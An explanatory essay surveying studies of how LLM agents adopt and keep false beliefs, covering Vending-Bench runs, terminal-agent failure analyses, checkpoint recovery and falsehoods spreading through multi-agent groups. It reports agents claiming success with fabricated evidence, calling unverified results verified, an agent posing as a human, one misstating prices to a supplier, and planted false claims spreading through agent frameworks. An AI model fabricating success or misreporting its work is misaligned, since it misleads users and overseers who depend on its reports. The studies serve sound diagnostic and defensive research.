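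The Arizona researchers also tested recovery by showing models their own false affirmations in new conversations, without the long exchanges that had led to them. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 corrected all of theirs, so these models evidently had the information needed to correct their mistakes. GPT-3.5 corrected only 32%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected none, but it had made only four.

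But a new conversation changes many things at once. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) describes a more controlled test, in which experimenters save a conversation at the point where a model first adopts a false answer. They then edit the saved messages and compare how the model continues, recording whether it gives the right answer, repeats the false one or declines to answer. If an edit brings back the right answer, the false one depended at least partly on the edited text. Finding out what the model's weights encode about the fact requires other evidence.

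## A vending-machine agent that believed its delivery had arrived

A chatbot that accepts a false statement may only repeat it, but an agent also acts on it and then has to interpret the results. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests language models by having them run a simulated vending machine. The paper describes several agents that misinterpreted the results of acting on a false belief.

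### The simulated business

The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It can search the web, email suppliers, and check its bank balance and what is in storage. It gives written instructions to a second agent for physical jobs, such as moving goods from storage to the machine. GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculates each day's sales from the prices, the weather, the date and the choice of products.

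A run lasts up to 2,000 messages but ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The agent's context holds only the latest 30,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one), but the agent can save notes elsewhere. Backlund and Petersson ran each of nine models five times and scored the runs by net worth, which is cash plus the wholesale value of unsold stock.

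Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, had the highest average net worth, $2,218. Its worst run ended at $476 with nothing sold. Only three of its five runs made a profit. The five runs total about $11,090, and the two unprofitable ones account for at most $976 of that, so the best run must have reached at least $3,370, about seven times the worst. In its best run, the agent tracked each product's stock and average sales and detected that weekends were busier. One person who tried the task for five hours finished with a net worth of $844, a gain of $344.

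### From a late delivery to the FBI

The shortest Sonnet run, which covered about 18 simulated days, went wrong when the agent mistakenly believed its goods had already arrived. Backlund and Petersson found this mistake in many failed runs. A supplier confirms an order by email and gives an expected arrival date. On the morning of that date, the agent assumes the goods are in storage, although they may not arrive until later in the day. It could instead check storage or wait for the separate email that announces each arrival.

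Instead, the agent told its assistant to restock the machine and got errors, because there was nothing to stock it with. It concluded that the vending system had broken down. By message 190 it was searching the web for emergency contacts, and it then wrote to an "Executive Team" about a critical failure. Checking storage again later would have resolved the problem here too.

A second false belief, which did not follow from the first, made the situation seem urgent. The agent assumed that it would fail after ten days without a sale, but the real condition was ten days in a row without paying the fee. It needed to go back to the rule to correct this mistake. The agent wrote that it had less than 24 hours left, although its $476 would pay the fee for another 238 days.

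The collapse probably needed both beliefs. If the agent had held only the first, it would have had months to discover that its goods had arrived, and if it had held only the second, it would probably have stocked the machine and sold something within a few days.

As the imagined deadline approached and no help came, the agent emailed a notice that the business was closing. From then on it treated the closure as a fact, although its own email was the only evidence. It could have looked for other signs that the business had closed.

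The next daily fee was a sign that the business was still open. The simulation charged $2, as it always had. The agent still believed the business had closed, so it decided that somebody was taking the money without permission. It complained of unauthorised charges, then addressed a report of "cyber financial crime" to the FBI. It could have explained the charge by comparing it with the daily fee it had been paying from the start.

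Whenever the agent failed to use a tool, the software told it to continue its mission. The agent answered that the business was dead and that the case now belonged to the police. Time in this simulation passes only when the agent uses a tool, so while it refused to act, no sale or delivery could occur to show that the business was still running. The agent apparently stayed in this state from message 391 until the run ended at message 1,076.

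### How contrary evidence can support a false belief

The failed restocking and the continuing fee were correct observations that contradicted the agent's beliefs. The agent accepted both but explained each with a new false belief, whereas a tracking filter's gate would have discarded them.

A small calculation shows how this can happen even when each step is reasonable. Suppose that on the morning of the expected date there is a 50% chance that the goods have come, and a 1% chance that the restocking system is broken. Restocking fails if the goods are missing or the system is broken. After a failure, the probability that the goods are late is

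0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 · 0.01) ≈ 99%.

Now suppose that the agent is 99.9% sure that the goods have come. After the same failure, the probability becomes

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 · 0.01) ≈ 9%.

The agent assigns the other 91% to a broken system. It updated correctly on the evidence, but because it was too sure of the delivery, it now also falsely believes that the system is broken. The numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest why further restocking attempts on the same morning would not have helped. Each would have failed and seemed to confirm the fault. Checking storage would directly test whether the delivery had arrived.

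In the second-shortest Sonnet run, the agent had not understood how to stock its machine. It attributed its poor sales to the location and began looking into permits for a new location. In the worst run of OpenAI's o3-mini, the agent also mistook goods in transit for delivered ones and looked for somebody to resolve the problem. Later it spent about 1,300 messages typing its tool commands as ordinary text, which had no effect.

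Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, checked storage once, before its goods arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It emailed the supplier every day, threatening legal action with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. At one point it demanded $30,926.50, including $272.50 for the goods, and it later claimed $54,520.50 in damages. The supplier had delivered the order, and the model would have found the goods if it had checked storage again.

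### Memory and recovery

One might suspect that the agents simply ran out of memory. If so, sales should stop at around the time the context fills up. Backlund and Petersson compared the two, and these four models show how much the order varied:

| Model | Average day on which the context was full | Average day on which sales stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51 | 102 |
| o3-mini | 52 | 86 |
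| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 111 | 25 |

Across all nine models, the correlation was only 0.17. In a separate test, GPT-4o mini did worse with a context of 60,000 tokens than with 10,000. The shorter context may have helped by removing the model's earlier mistakes, which would fit with self-conditioning, but the test did not examine this. The averages also don't rule out forgetting. Once the context is full, old messages drop out continually, so an agent that fails on day 102 may have lost a fact it needed.

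A false statement eventually drops out of the agent's context unless the agent repeats it. The Sonnet agent kept writing in its replies that its business was dead, so the claim stayed in its context.

Agents rarely recovered, but one using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did. At message 245, it announced that its business had failed, and it did nothing useful for more than 700 messages. Then it began to write its replies as a story about an agent in despair, and in the story the agent checked its inbox. At message 1,081, it noticed the date on a delivery email it had already seen. The email had arrived after it tried to restock, so the goods had not been there at the time. It then restocked the machine and made some sales.

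Google described a similar problem, which it called context poisoning, in its 2025 report on Gemini 2.5. When the model played Pokémon, misinformation about the game got into its goals and summaries and could take a long time to undo. A false summary is hard to correct if it replaces the messages it was based on, because the model can no longer check it against them. A false goal does harm in a different way, by influencing where the model goes next in the game and therefore what evidence it sees.

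### What newer models do

The best newer models no longer decline over a long run. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* simulates a year and adds difficulties such as late deliveries, dishonest suppliers and suppliers that go out of business. Some of these difficulties come from experience with real vending machines. The agent running one at Anthropic's office claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the benchmark with an average final balance of $15,515. Andon Labs reports that the top models used their tools at a steady rate all year, whereas the leading models in the original test used theirs much less after about 120 days.

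The comparison is not exact, because the new version also gives agents better tools for notes and reminders. Averages can also hide an occasional run that one mistaken belief has ruined. The scores are also low enough to be consistent with a lot of ordinary mismanagement. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year.

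False beliefs still cost these agents money. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* quotes Andon Labs on a run in which GPT-5.1 paid a supplier before getting an order specification, then found that the supplier had gone out of business. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) notes that models misremember prices "all the time", but all three models in its title averaged more than $9,000.

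Some false statements in these runs don't reflect a false belief. Claude Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower amounts. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up.

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a closer match to the failed restocking. Its agents had 20 simulated machines, a shared warehouse and 40,000 yuan for 180 days. In one run, an agent using the Chinese model Kimi K3 tried to restock seven sites on day 170. It had seen that the warehouse held 4,701 items in total, but there were too few of the products it wanted, and an order was still on its way. The simulator rejected all 49 of its requests. The agent ended the day and waited for the delivery.

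The Sonnet agent should have done this, but the newer agent had an easier task. *AutoVend* gives a reason for each rejection and lists orders in transit every morning. Its runs continue after the cash is gone, so the agent has no ten-day rule to misremember.

All 15 runs, three for each of five models, ended with more than the starting capital, but four of the five models earned less on average than a simple program that ordered stock by fixed rules. Shi and colleagues give examples of errors that lasted without causing a collapse, though they do not claim to know how common these are. In another Kimi K3 run, the agent placed the same order for 21 products six times in about a month, although some of them were not selling. For one such product, it ordered 80 more when the warehouse already held 2,158.

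An agent can also correct a mistake without fixing its cause, and then make the same mistake again. On day 163, an agent using GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product to each of four sites when only three units were left. After the simulator rejected the requests, the agent sent the three units to one site. On day 168, it made the same four impossible requests and corrected them in the same way.

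## Where 1,279 failed agent runs went wrong

Two studies from 2026 examined 1,279 failed runs in total, far more than the handful of vending-machine runs, which can't show how often a false belief ruins an agent's work or how early it enters. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,184 failures by agents that type commands into a computer terminal. Wang and colleagues, who described the renamed chat account, studied 95 failures, mostly by systems in which several agents share a task.

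Zhao and colleagues used Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks whose automatic tests check only the final state of the computer. They combined seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with three scaffolds, the programs that pass commands and results between a model and the machine. This produced 1,794 complete runs of 89 tasks, of which 610 succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, then two people read each failed run and decided its final labels.

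### The delay between an error and its first symptom

The annotators marked up to three steps in each failed run. The decisive error is the one that determined the failure, which may not be the first mistake. Lock-in is the point after which the annotators saw no successful correction. The first symptom is the first outward sign of trouble, such as an error message.

In one run, an agent using GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2 it issued a command to find the repository and move into it. The command printed nothing and didn't move the agent, but the agent assumed it had worked. By step 6, which the annotators marked as the point of lock-in, the agent was fully committed to the wrong folder. It wrote page after page there, and the first symptom appeared only at step 23, when it tried to save its work and got an error saying the folder was not a repository.

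Half of the failed runs had made their decisive error by step 7, and half had locked in by about step 12. Of the runs that showed a symptom, half had done so by about step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps.

The median gap between a run's error and its lock-in was one step. About 39% of runs locked in at the same step as the error, while 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps. Subtracting the median error step from the median lock-in step gives five, but that isn't how long agents typically have to recover. Suppose three runs make their errors at steps 2, 7 and 30 and lock in at steps 12, 8 and 31. The medians are 7 and 12, but two of the three runs had only one step in between.

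Zhao and colleagues call a run "unrecoverable" if they saw no recovery in it. They don't claim that recovery was impossible. Even at step 23, the website agent might have looked for the repository and moved its files there.

Wang and colleagues looked for the earliest fault that led to the failure. In the 88 runs where they could compare positions, this fault occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run. The symptom, which they define as the wrong final answer or the end of the run, came later by a median of 67% of the run's length.

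### Contrary evidence that agents didn't use

Zhao and colleagues attribute 57.9% of decisive errors to what they call epistemic causes, in which the agent ignored, forgot or misread information available to it. Missing knowledge or skill accounts for 32.8%, and obstacles in the environment for 9.4%. The largest single cause, at 30.7%, is a false premise, meaning an assumption the agent acted on without checking. Epistemic errors were the largest group for all 21 combinations of model and scaffold, with shares from 44% to 80%.

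One agent using Gemini had to create a shared folder at a particular location. It tried using sudo, a program that runs commands with administrator rights, and got the message that sudo was not found. The program wasn't installed, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission. It then sent two commands, joined so that the second would run only if the first succeeded. The first was to create the folder without sudo, and the second was to create a user group with sudo. The same message came back, which implied that the first command had succeeded and the folder now existed. The agent took the message as another sign that it lacked permission and built everything in a different place, with the access rules set on the wrong folder.

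Wang and colleagues searched systematically for such evidence. In 68 of their 95 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, and in 32 of these it was already there when the error entered. Agents acted on the evidence in only seven of the 68 runs, and in one run no agent saw it. In the other 60 (88%), the evidence was in an agent's input but agents did not act on it. No agent mentioned it in 41 of these runs, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. For example, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

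These percentages probably make the missed evidence look more obvious than it was. An annotator who knows a run failed can search the record for the line that contradicts the error, but the agent had to pick out that line among many others without knowing anything was wrong. The study also has no successful runs for comparison. Successful agents may ignore just as many contradictions, but about beliefs that don't affect the result.

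### What agents did after lock-in

Zhao and colleagues classified each failed run by what the agent spent most of its remaining steps doing. "Wasted steps" is the total number of steps after lock-in across the runs.

| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
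| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Runs checks that can't change the result | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claims success with made-up evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Fabricated success appeared in 26% of failed runs, counting those where it wasn't the main behaviour. In 84% of these cases the fabrication began at or after lock-in, so it was usually a consequence of the failure. It can still mislead the user, or another program that relies on the result.

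The second row shows the most damaging failures. These agents detected that something was wrong but misdiagnosed it, and each repair was reasonable given that diagnosis.

Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in attempts to replan. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs, and there was some response in 34, usually a new plan or another try. None of these responses fully removed the wrong state, and only four removed part of it. One of the systems, Magentic-One, has a coordinating agent that records progress and can detect when the team is stuck in a loop. It often did, but the new plan changed the next action and kept the belief that caused the loop, and the loop came back in a different form.

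Suppose an agent believes that a report is in folder A when it is in folder B. It browses A and finds nothing, so it searches A by name, then by date, then by content. All four attempts are certain to fail because they depend on the same false belief. If they were independent and each had a 50% chance of success, they would all fail only about 6% of the time. Each failure is evidence against the belief, but it helps only if the agent questions the folder as well as the search method.

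### Why an earlier checkpoint is often not enough

Software can also save an agent's state at intervals and return to a saved copy, called a checkpoint, when something goes wrong. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the restored agent would have repeated it. In one system, for example, a managing agent sometimes passed its team a garbled version of the user's question, and restoring a team member's state would have left it with the same garbled question. In the last four runs, the falsehood had reached state that the agents shared, which restoring one agent doesn't change.

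A checkpoint also has to predate the error. Suppose a run matches the medians from the terminal study, with an error at step 7 and a symptom at step 16, and the software saves a checkpoint every five steps. The checkpoints from steps 10 and 15 both contain the false belief, so the software has to return to the one from step 5, but nothing at step 16 indicates that it must go back that far.

### Runs that recovered

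In the terminal study, 71% of the successful runs contained at least one error, which an analysis of failed runs alone would miss. Of the runs with an error, about 433 succeeded and 1,184 failed, a success rate of roughly 27%. Successful recoveries took a median of five steps, while failed attempts took a median of twelve.

Error signals appeared about equally often in successful runs (74%) and failed ones (72%). Agents reacted to at least one signal in 92% of successful runs, but did so before lock-in in 37% of failed runs. Part of this gap follows from the definitions. A successful run has no lock-in, so the agent has the whole run to react, while a failed run often locks in before any signal appears. The comparison therefore doesn't show that making agents more responsive would close the gap.

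*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* reports a similar recovery rate, with agents solving the task in 30.5% of runs after a first mistake. The two results are only partly independent, because both studies took runs from the same public collection. On terminal tasks, the next step was wrong 5.3% of the time after a correct step and 58.1% of the time after a wrong one. Some of that increase may come from hard stretches of a task, which would produce several errors in a row even if none caused the next.

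On software repair tasks, agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of the tasks, because failing tests exposed the errors. On terminal tasks, they usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19%. So noticing an error isn't enough if nothing in the environment confirms whether the repair worked.

Agents recover more easily from minor errors. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, counted errors in 1,259 runs of web and desktop tasks, including errors that didn't affect the result. Agents resolved 725 of the 1,403 errors without help, often within a few steps. In one run, an agent booking a flight typed the departure airport into the browser's address bar. It noticed the mistake on the next step and soon reopened the airline's site. In 172 cases the agent resolved the error without any sign of having recognised it.

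### Testing the labels by running the agent again

Most of these findings depend on judging where a finished run went wrong. In the study by Wang and colleagues, a language model, Claude, made those judgments, and no human annotated the same runs under the same protocol. An older set of human labels, which mark the step whose correction would have avoided the failure, gives a partial check. Claude's choice was within one step of the human label in 52 of 88 runs. Of the 88 runs, Claude chose an earlier step than the label in 37 and a later one in 11. Earlier choices are expected because Claude was looking for the first fault.

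In 55% of the Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then printed an answer that no agent had written. A false belief may already have damaged such a run, but it didn't produce that answer.

Another way to find a cause is to change something and run the agent again. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step of a failed run and re-executes everything after it to see whether the run then succeeds. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the computer's state at many points in a failed run and let the agent continue from each one several times. The share of continuations that succeeded estimates the agent's chance of success at that point. In one software repair run, 9 of 32 continuations succeeded from just before step 6. At step 6 the agent ran a search that led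 it to the wrong part of the program, and from then on 0 of 32 succeeded.

Shen and colleagues did this for 47 failed runs, using 15,576 continuations in all. They also asked four OpenAI models to mark the first mistake in each run. For 66% of the marks, the agent's chance of success didn't fall at the marked step. Only 7 of 162 marks were on the step with the largest fall. A human annotator labelled some of the same runs, and the chance of success also didn't fall at five of the ten human labels tested.

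This is a reason for caution about the terminal study's labels, but it doesn't refute them, because the annotators were looking for the error that determined the failure, not the first mistake. It also suggests that not every failure has one decisive step. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success declined over several steps, and no single step accounted for half of the loss. *Locating Hidden Failures* similarly found no clear turning point in about 43% of failed runs.

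The experiment does support the claim that failures start early. The largest fall in the chance of success came at a median of 28% of the way through the run, and in 35 of the 47 runs it came while the agent was still reading files or making its first edit. The evidence comes from one model on 21 tasks that it solved only some of the time, but a smaller model from the same family gave a similar result.

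### Checking earlier

Wang and colleagues also assessed which safeguards had a chance to catch each error. An independent judge that read the unused evidence had a chance in 74% of runs, a task description fixed at the start in 67%, and checking beliefs against the environment before acting in 43%. They didn't rerun the agents with any of these safeguards, and a judge might see the evidence and still not act on it, as the agents did.

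Zhao and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge of whether a run had already locked in, but never let it interrupt an agent. They gave it the opening part of 600 runs, half of them failures, cut off at various points. Its positive verdicts were correct 82% of the time (precision), but it caught only 18.2% of the locked-in cases (recall) when given just the name of the task, and 28.8% when also given the main requirements. For runs that began with a false premise, the requirements raised recall from 15% to 32%. The median warning time before lock-in was zero, so the judge mostly confirmed failures that had already happened.

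A specially trained checker can do better at choosing among finished attempts. *Locating Hidden Failures* introduced Scout, a small model trained on labelled mistakes. When Scout chose among several attempts at each task, success on Terminal-Bench rose from 81.8% for a single attempt to 90.2%. On a set of software repair tasks, it rose from 75.6% to 78%. This doesn't show that Scout could rescue a run in progress, because it can choose a run that avoided the false belief without correcting the belief in the others. Choosing among attempts this way also requires that they leave no lasting effects outside the test.

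Shen and colleagues did intervene in 30 of the failed runs. In each, they found a point, on average at step 7, where starting the task afresh looked better than continuing. They then made 240 fresh starts, each limited to the steps that remained, and 39% succeeded, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing. A fresh start discards the false belief along with everything else the agent has learned. But finding the right moment took hundreds of trial continuations per run, too many for ordinary use. Restarting wherever a language model marked a mistake needs less computation, but it lowered the expected success rate by 3 to 8 percentage points. One reason is that the newest models used as judges also found mistakes in eight of ten successful runs, and restarting those would throw away work that was going to succeed.

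Duan and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the errors that agents resolve unaided, and propose predicting which errors will persist before intervening. Checking a belief before acting on it avoids much of this problem, because the agent loses little if the belief turns out to be true. In *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026), the system states what an action should achieve before running it, lists specific ways that could be wrong, and tests them against the environment. One such test for the website agent would have been to print the current folder before building there.

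A simpler check might have missed that error. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes a gate that rejects badly formed commands before they take effect, for example by comparing a command's options with those the installed tool accepts. The website agent's command was well formed, but the agent was wrong about where the command had taken it.

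## One falsehood placed in a group of AI agents

When several agents share a task, one agent's output becomes part of another's context, and the second agent can mistake an unchecked assumption for a finding. For example, a planner may write, without checking, that a project needs version 2 of a program. A coder then writes code for version 2, and a reviewer that has read both messages approves the code because it matches the plan.

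Developers build groups of AI agents partly because they hope the agents will catch one another's mistakes. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Spark to Fire* by placing a single false claim in a group and following it from message to message.

### Repeating a claim and adopting it

They count an agent as adopting a claim if its output implies the claim, or if its conclusion or action would no longer hold without it. The coder has adopted the claim about version 2 if its code depends on that version, even if the code never mentions it. A reviewer who writes "the plan names version 2, but the manual requires version 1" has repeated the claim without adopting it. A search for "version 2" would miss the coder and wrongly count the reviewer as having adopted the claim.

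Xie and colleagues say a group has reached false consensus when the share of agents that have adopted a false claim stays above a chosen level for a set number of rounds.

### A threshold for early growth

Their model of how a claim spreads resembles models of epidemics. Let sᵢ be the probability that agent i currently holds the false claim. In each round, every agent it reads that holds the claim has a probability β of getting it to adopt the claim too. An agent that already holds the claim drops it with probability δ, which covers forgetting, self-correction and outside checks. If agent i reads agents j and k, then

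new sᵢ = (1 − δ) · sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ) · [1 − (1 − β · sⱼ) · (1 − β · sₖ)].

The first term is the chance that the agent held the claim and kept it. The second is the chance that the agent did not hold the claim and at least one of the other two passed it on. Each additional colleague the agent reads adds one factor inside the square brackets.

The communication matrix A records who reads whom, with a 1 in row i and column j if agent i reads agent j, and a 0 otherwise. While few agents hold the claim, the formula simplifies, and the growth factor per round is approximately

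1 − δ + β · ρ(A).

Here ρ(A) is the spectral radius of the matrix, the factor by which the number of possible message routes eventually grows each round. If every agent reads three others, ρ(A) is 3. If a manager exchanges messages with three workers who don't read one another, a message from the manager reaches all three in one round and comes back from each of them in the next. The number of routes triples every two rounds, so ρ(A) is √3, about 1.7.

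The growth factor is above 1 when β · ρ(A) is greater than δ. For four agents that all read one another, with β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025, the growth factor is 0.975 + 0.37 · 3, or about 2.1. The table compares simple multiplication by this factor with the full model, both starting from one agent that holds the claim.

| Round | Expected number of agents with the claim, by the growth factor alone | By the full model |
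|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 9.1 | 3.6 |

The growth factor is useful for only about one round, because the group soon runs out of agents to persuade. The full model levels off at about 3.9 of the four agents persuaded.

With these numbers, getting agents to drop the claim sooner would not be enough to prevent early growth. Even if every agent dropped it after each round (δ = 1), one agent would still pass it to 1.11 others on average. Reducing β would prevent early growth, but at the original δ, β would have to fall below about 0.008.

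The values of β and δ come from an experiment with five agents, where the growth factor would be about 2.5. Xie and colleagues gave one agent a random, meaningless codeword and counted every agent whose output contained that exact string. This measures repetition, which they distinguish from adoption in their own definition. They also fitted the model to the group's average curve, starting every agent at the same probability, so β doesn't directly measure how often one agent persuades another.

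They later fitted the model to logs of meaningful falsehoods. For AutoGen, a program in which agents share one conversation, β was again about 0.36. Overall, the model fit these logs much less closely, with a typical error of about 17 percentage points, compared with about 4 for the codeword in the all-to-all group.

### A chain with no way back

The threshold fails for one common arrangement, the one-way chain. In the layered group that Xie and colleagues tested, five agents formed such a chain, and each read only the agent before it. No message can travel more than four steps, so ρ(A) is zero. Since β · 0 can't exceed δ, the criterion predicts no growth.

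Yet after five rounds, an average of 92% of the agents had the codeword. The fitted β for this chain was 0.92. Taken at face value, that means the codeword has a 0.92⁴, or 72%, chance of reaching the last agent on the first pass, and it has more chances in later rounds.

The criterion tests whether a falsehood can keep growing by circulating through loops. A chain has no loops, so in the model the claim must eventually die out. But at the fitted δ of 0.005, an agent needs about 138 rounds to have an even chance of dropping the claim, far longer than the task lasts. For a chain, the chance that the claim reaches the last agent before the work is finished is more informative than the criterion. Xie and colleagues describe their indicator as a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

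### Six ways of organising agents

The main experiments used six software frameworks for organising agents. LangChain and MetaGPT pass work along a chain. In AutoGen and CAMEL, all agents read a shared conversation. CrewAI and LangGraph use a coordinator that directs workers. Each group had three or four agents.

In one experiment, Xie and colleagues placed a falsehood in the first agent's standing instructions, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. Every agent eventually adopted it in five of the six frameworks, and 89% did in the sixth, LangChain. The reviewers or quality checkers in some groups did not reliably stop the spread. The test made the notice hard to reject, because developers train language models to follow their instructions, and the later agents received the notice from an agent that treated it as settled.

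In the two frameworks with a coordinator, all agents adopted the falsehood when it started with the coordinator. When it started with a worker, the adoption rate was 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. The worker's claim had to pass through the coordinator to reach anyone else. LangGraph's coordinator also chooses which worker acts next, so in some runs the worker with the falsehood may have had little chance to pass it on.

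Xie and colleagues then placed false claims in ordinary messages and checked whether the group's final product contained them. The tasks were data analysis, mathematics and science questions, with 60 runs for each combination of framework, task and wording. A plainly stated falsehood rarely reached the final product, though it did in 46.7% of MetaGPT's mathematics runs. When a falsehood was worded to fit the agent's role and look like a normal requirement of the job, it reached the final product in 77% to 100% of runs in every framework except CrewAI, where the range was 32% to 52%.

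A group may therefore reject a falsehood in one wording and accept it in another. A single β for the whole group doesn't capture this difference. The threshold doesn't explain the differences between frameworks either. With the values fitted to these logs, all four frameworks with loops are well above it, including CrewAI, the most resistant. The two chains have a ρ(A) of zero, yet the falsehood got through in about 95% of their runs.

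Xie and colleagues also argue that a false claim is harder to correct later, because later work builds on it. On average, they counted 1.0 rounds of contaminated work before a correction at step 2, 2.9 before one at step 4 and 3.9 before one at step 6. These counts show that a late correction has more work to undo, but not how often the group accepted the correction or repaired the work.

### A chain that reduced false claims

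Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found that passing an answer along a chain of agents can improve it. They ran 500 chains on questions from ten fields, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B. Each agent read the question and all earlier answers, then wrote a new version. To score an answer, software split it into claims and rated how well reference facts and a language model's judgment supported each one. A score of 0 means full support and 1 means none.

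In chains of three agents, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last, a growth factor of about 0.8 per handover. Jamshidi and colleagues measured factual accuracy separately. It fell from 0.789 to 0.769, so the later agents also lost or damaged some correct content.

The score may have fallen without agents removing any false claims. Suppose an answer makes five claims, two of them false and unsupported, and the next agent keeps all five and adds three well-supported ones. The unsupported share drops from 40% to 25%, but both false claims remain, and anyone who acts on one is no better off.

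Still, the contrast with the data-source notice is plausible. A model that rewrites an answer about photosynthesis can compare it with what it has learned about the subject, but it has no such knowledge of where a particular company keeps its data. The falsehoods in the framework experiments also arrived as instructions or requirements, which an agent has less reason to question than another agent's draft. No experiment has yet varied these conditions one at a time, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

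### Tracing claims and sending them back

To stop a falsehood between agents, Xie and colleagues added a program that intercepts every message before anyone else reads it. It splits the message into separate claims and compares each with a record of confirmed claims, their origins and their links to one another. Then it sorts them:

- A claim that follows from the confirmed record goes through.
- A claim that contradicts the record goes back to its author with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite the message.
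- Any other claim counts as uncertain. Depending on the setting, the program either checks it against outside evidence or passes it on with a warning and keeps it out of the confirmed record.

The fastest setting does not check uncertain claims, the balanced one checks only those from influential agents such as coordinators, and the strictest checks them all. The table shows averages over three frameworks and includes plainly stated falsehoods, which often fail even without a safeguard.

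| Safeguard | Final product free of the falsehood | Free of it and usable | Tokens per usable product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own message | 32% | 32% | 12,700 |
| A filter that blocks whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,900 |
| Rules on which agent may act next | 76% | 16% | 13,300 |
| Tracing, fastest setting | 89% | 88% | 21,200 |
| Tracing, balanced setting | 93% | 91% | 30,800 |
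| Tracing, strictest setting | 94% | 93% | 57,600 |

The filter and the routing rules kept many falsehoods out by stopping the group from finishing its work. Tracing did better because it could remove one claim and let the rest of the message through. Self-review almost always failed against claims that fitted the agent's role, leaving only 1% to 19% of final products clean.

Tracing was less reliable in LangGraph. The fastest setting kept only 58% of products clean on one type of role-fitted claim, and no setting kept more than 77% clean on the other.

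Detection alone barely helped. When Xie and colleagues kept the checks but switched off blocking and rewriting, only 3.1% of products were clean, compared with 2.2% with no safeguard at all. This is consistent with the failed runs in which agents mentioned contrary evidence but carried on as before.

In AutoGen, the fitted β fell from 0.26 to 0.05 with tracing. The share of agents holding the claim at the end fell from 76% to 17% in the fastest setting and 8% in the strictest. But a β of 0.05 is still above the threshold, since the fitted δ was zero. According to the model, the safeguard slowed the falsehood enough for the task to finish before it spread widely, and a longer task might give it time to do so.

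If a false claim got into the method's record of confirmed claims, the program would send back true claims that contradicted it, much as the trolley's gate rejected true readings once the estimate was wrong. When the small language model that did the first comparison judged that the evidence supported a claim, it was right about four times in five in a test on labelled examples.

Sending a message back before anyone reads it is also easier than undoing its effects later. The program can reconstruct a claim's path from old logs, which would help people find the agents and documents it reached, but they would still have to repair whatever those agents had built.

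### False memories that outlast their source

A falsehood can persist in more places when a group of agents keeps memories and publishes documents. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a simulated network to study this. Some agents, called fabricators, were told to promote a false claim. The honest agents could accept the claim, reject it or remain uncertain.

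In each round, an agent searched a small simulated web, read messages from its neighbours, consulted its memory, took a position and then updated its memory. Honest agents that accepted the claim also published an article supporting it, which others could find in the next round. The web started with only accurate background pages. Each of the 540 false claims assigned something to a category it did not belong to, and the claims ranged from highly plausible to impossible.

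Yu and colleagues tested ten models and measured acceptance by the position each agent reported. Acceptance among honest agents reached 96% at its highest. They caution that when all the honest agents accept a claim in the first round, the fabricators' articles may have convinced each one directly, without the claim spreading among the honest agents.

Republished articles can make one source look like many. Suppose an agent gives a claim a 10% chance of being true, and each independent article supporting it should double the odds. Six such articles would raise the probability to 88%. If five of them only repeat the first, the correct figure is 18%. An agent that sees the articles but not their origins can't tell which calculation applies. This is one reason to record where claims come from.

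The fabricators then stopped sending messages and publishing articles, but the old articles and the honest agents' memories remained, and acceptance barely fell. The growth factor, as used earlier for a single error, stayed close to 1 without further input from the fabricators. Acceptance also stayed high in runs where honest agents never published anything, so their articles weren't necessary for the claim to be accepted.

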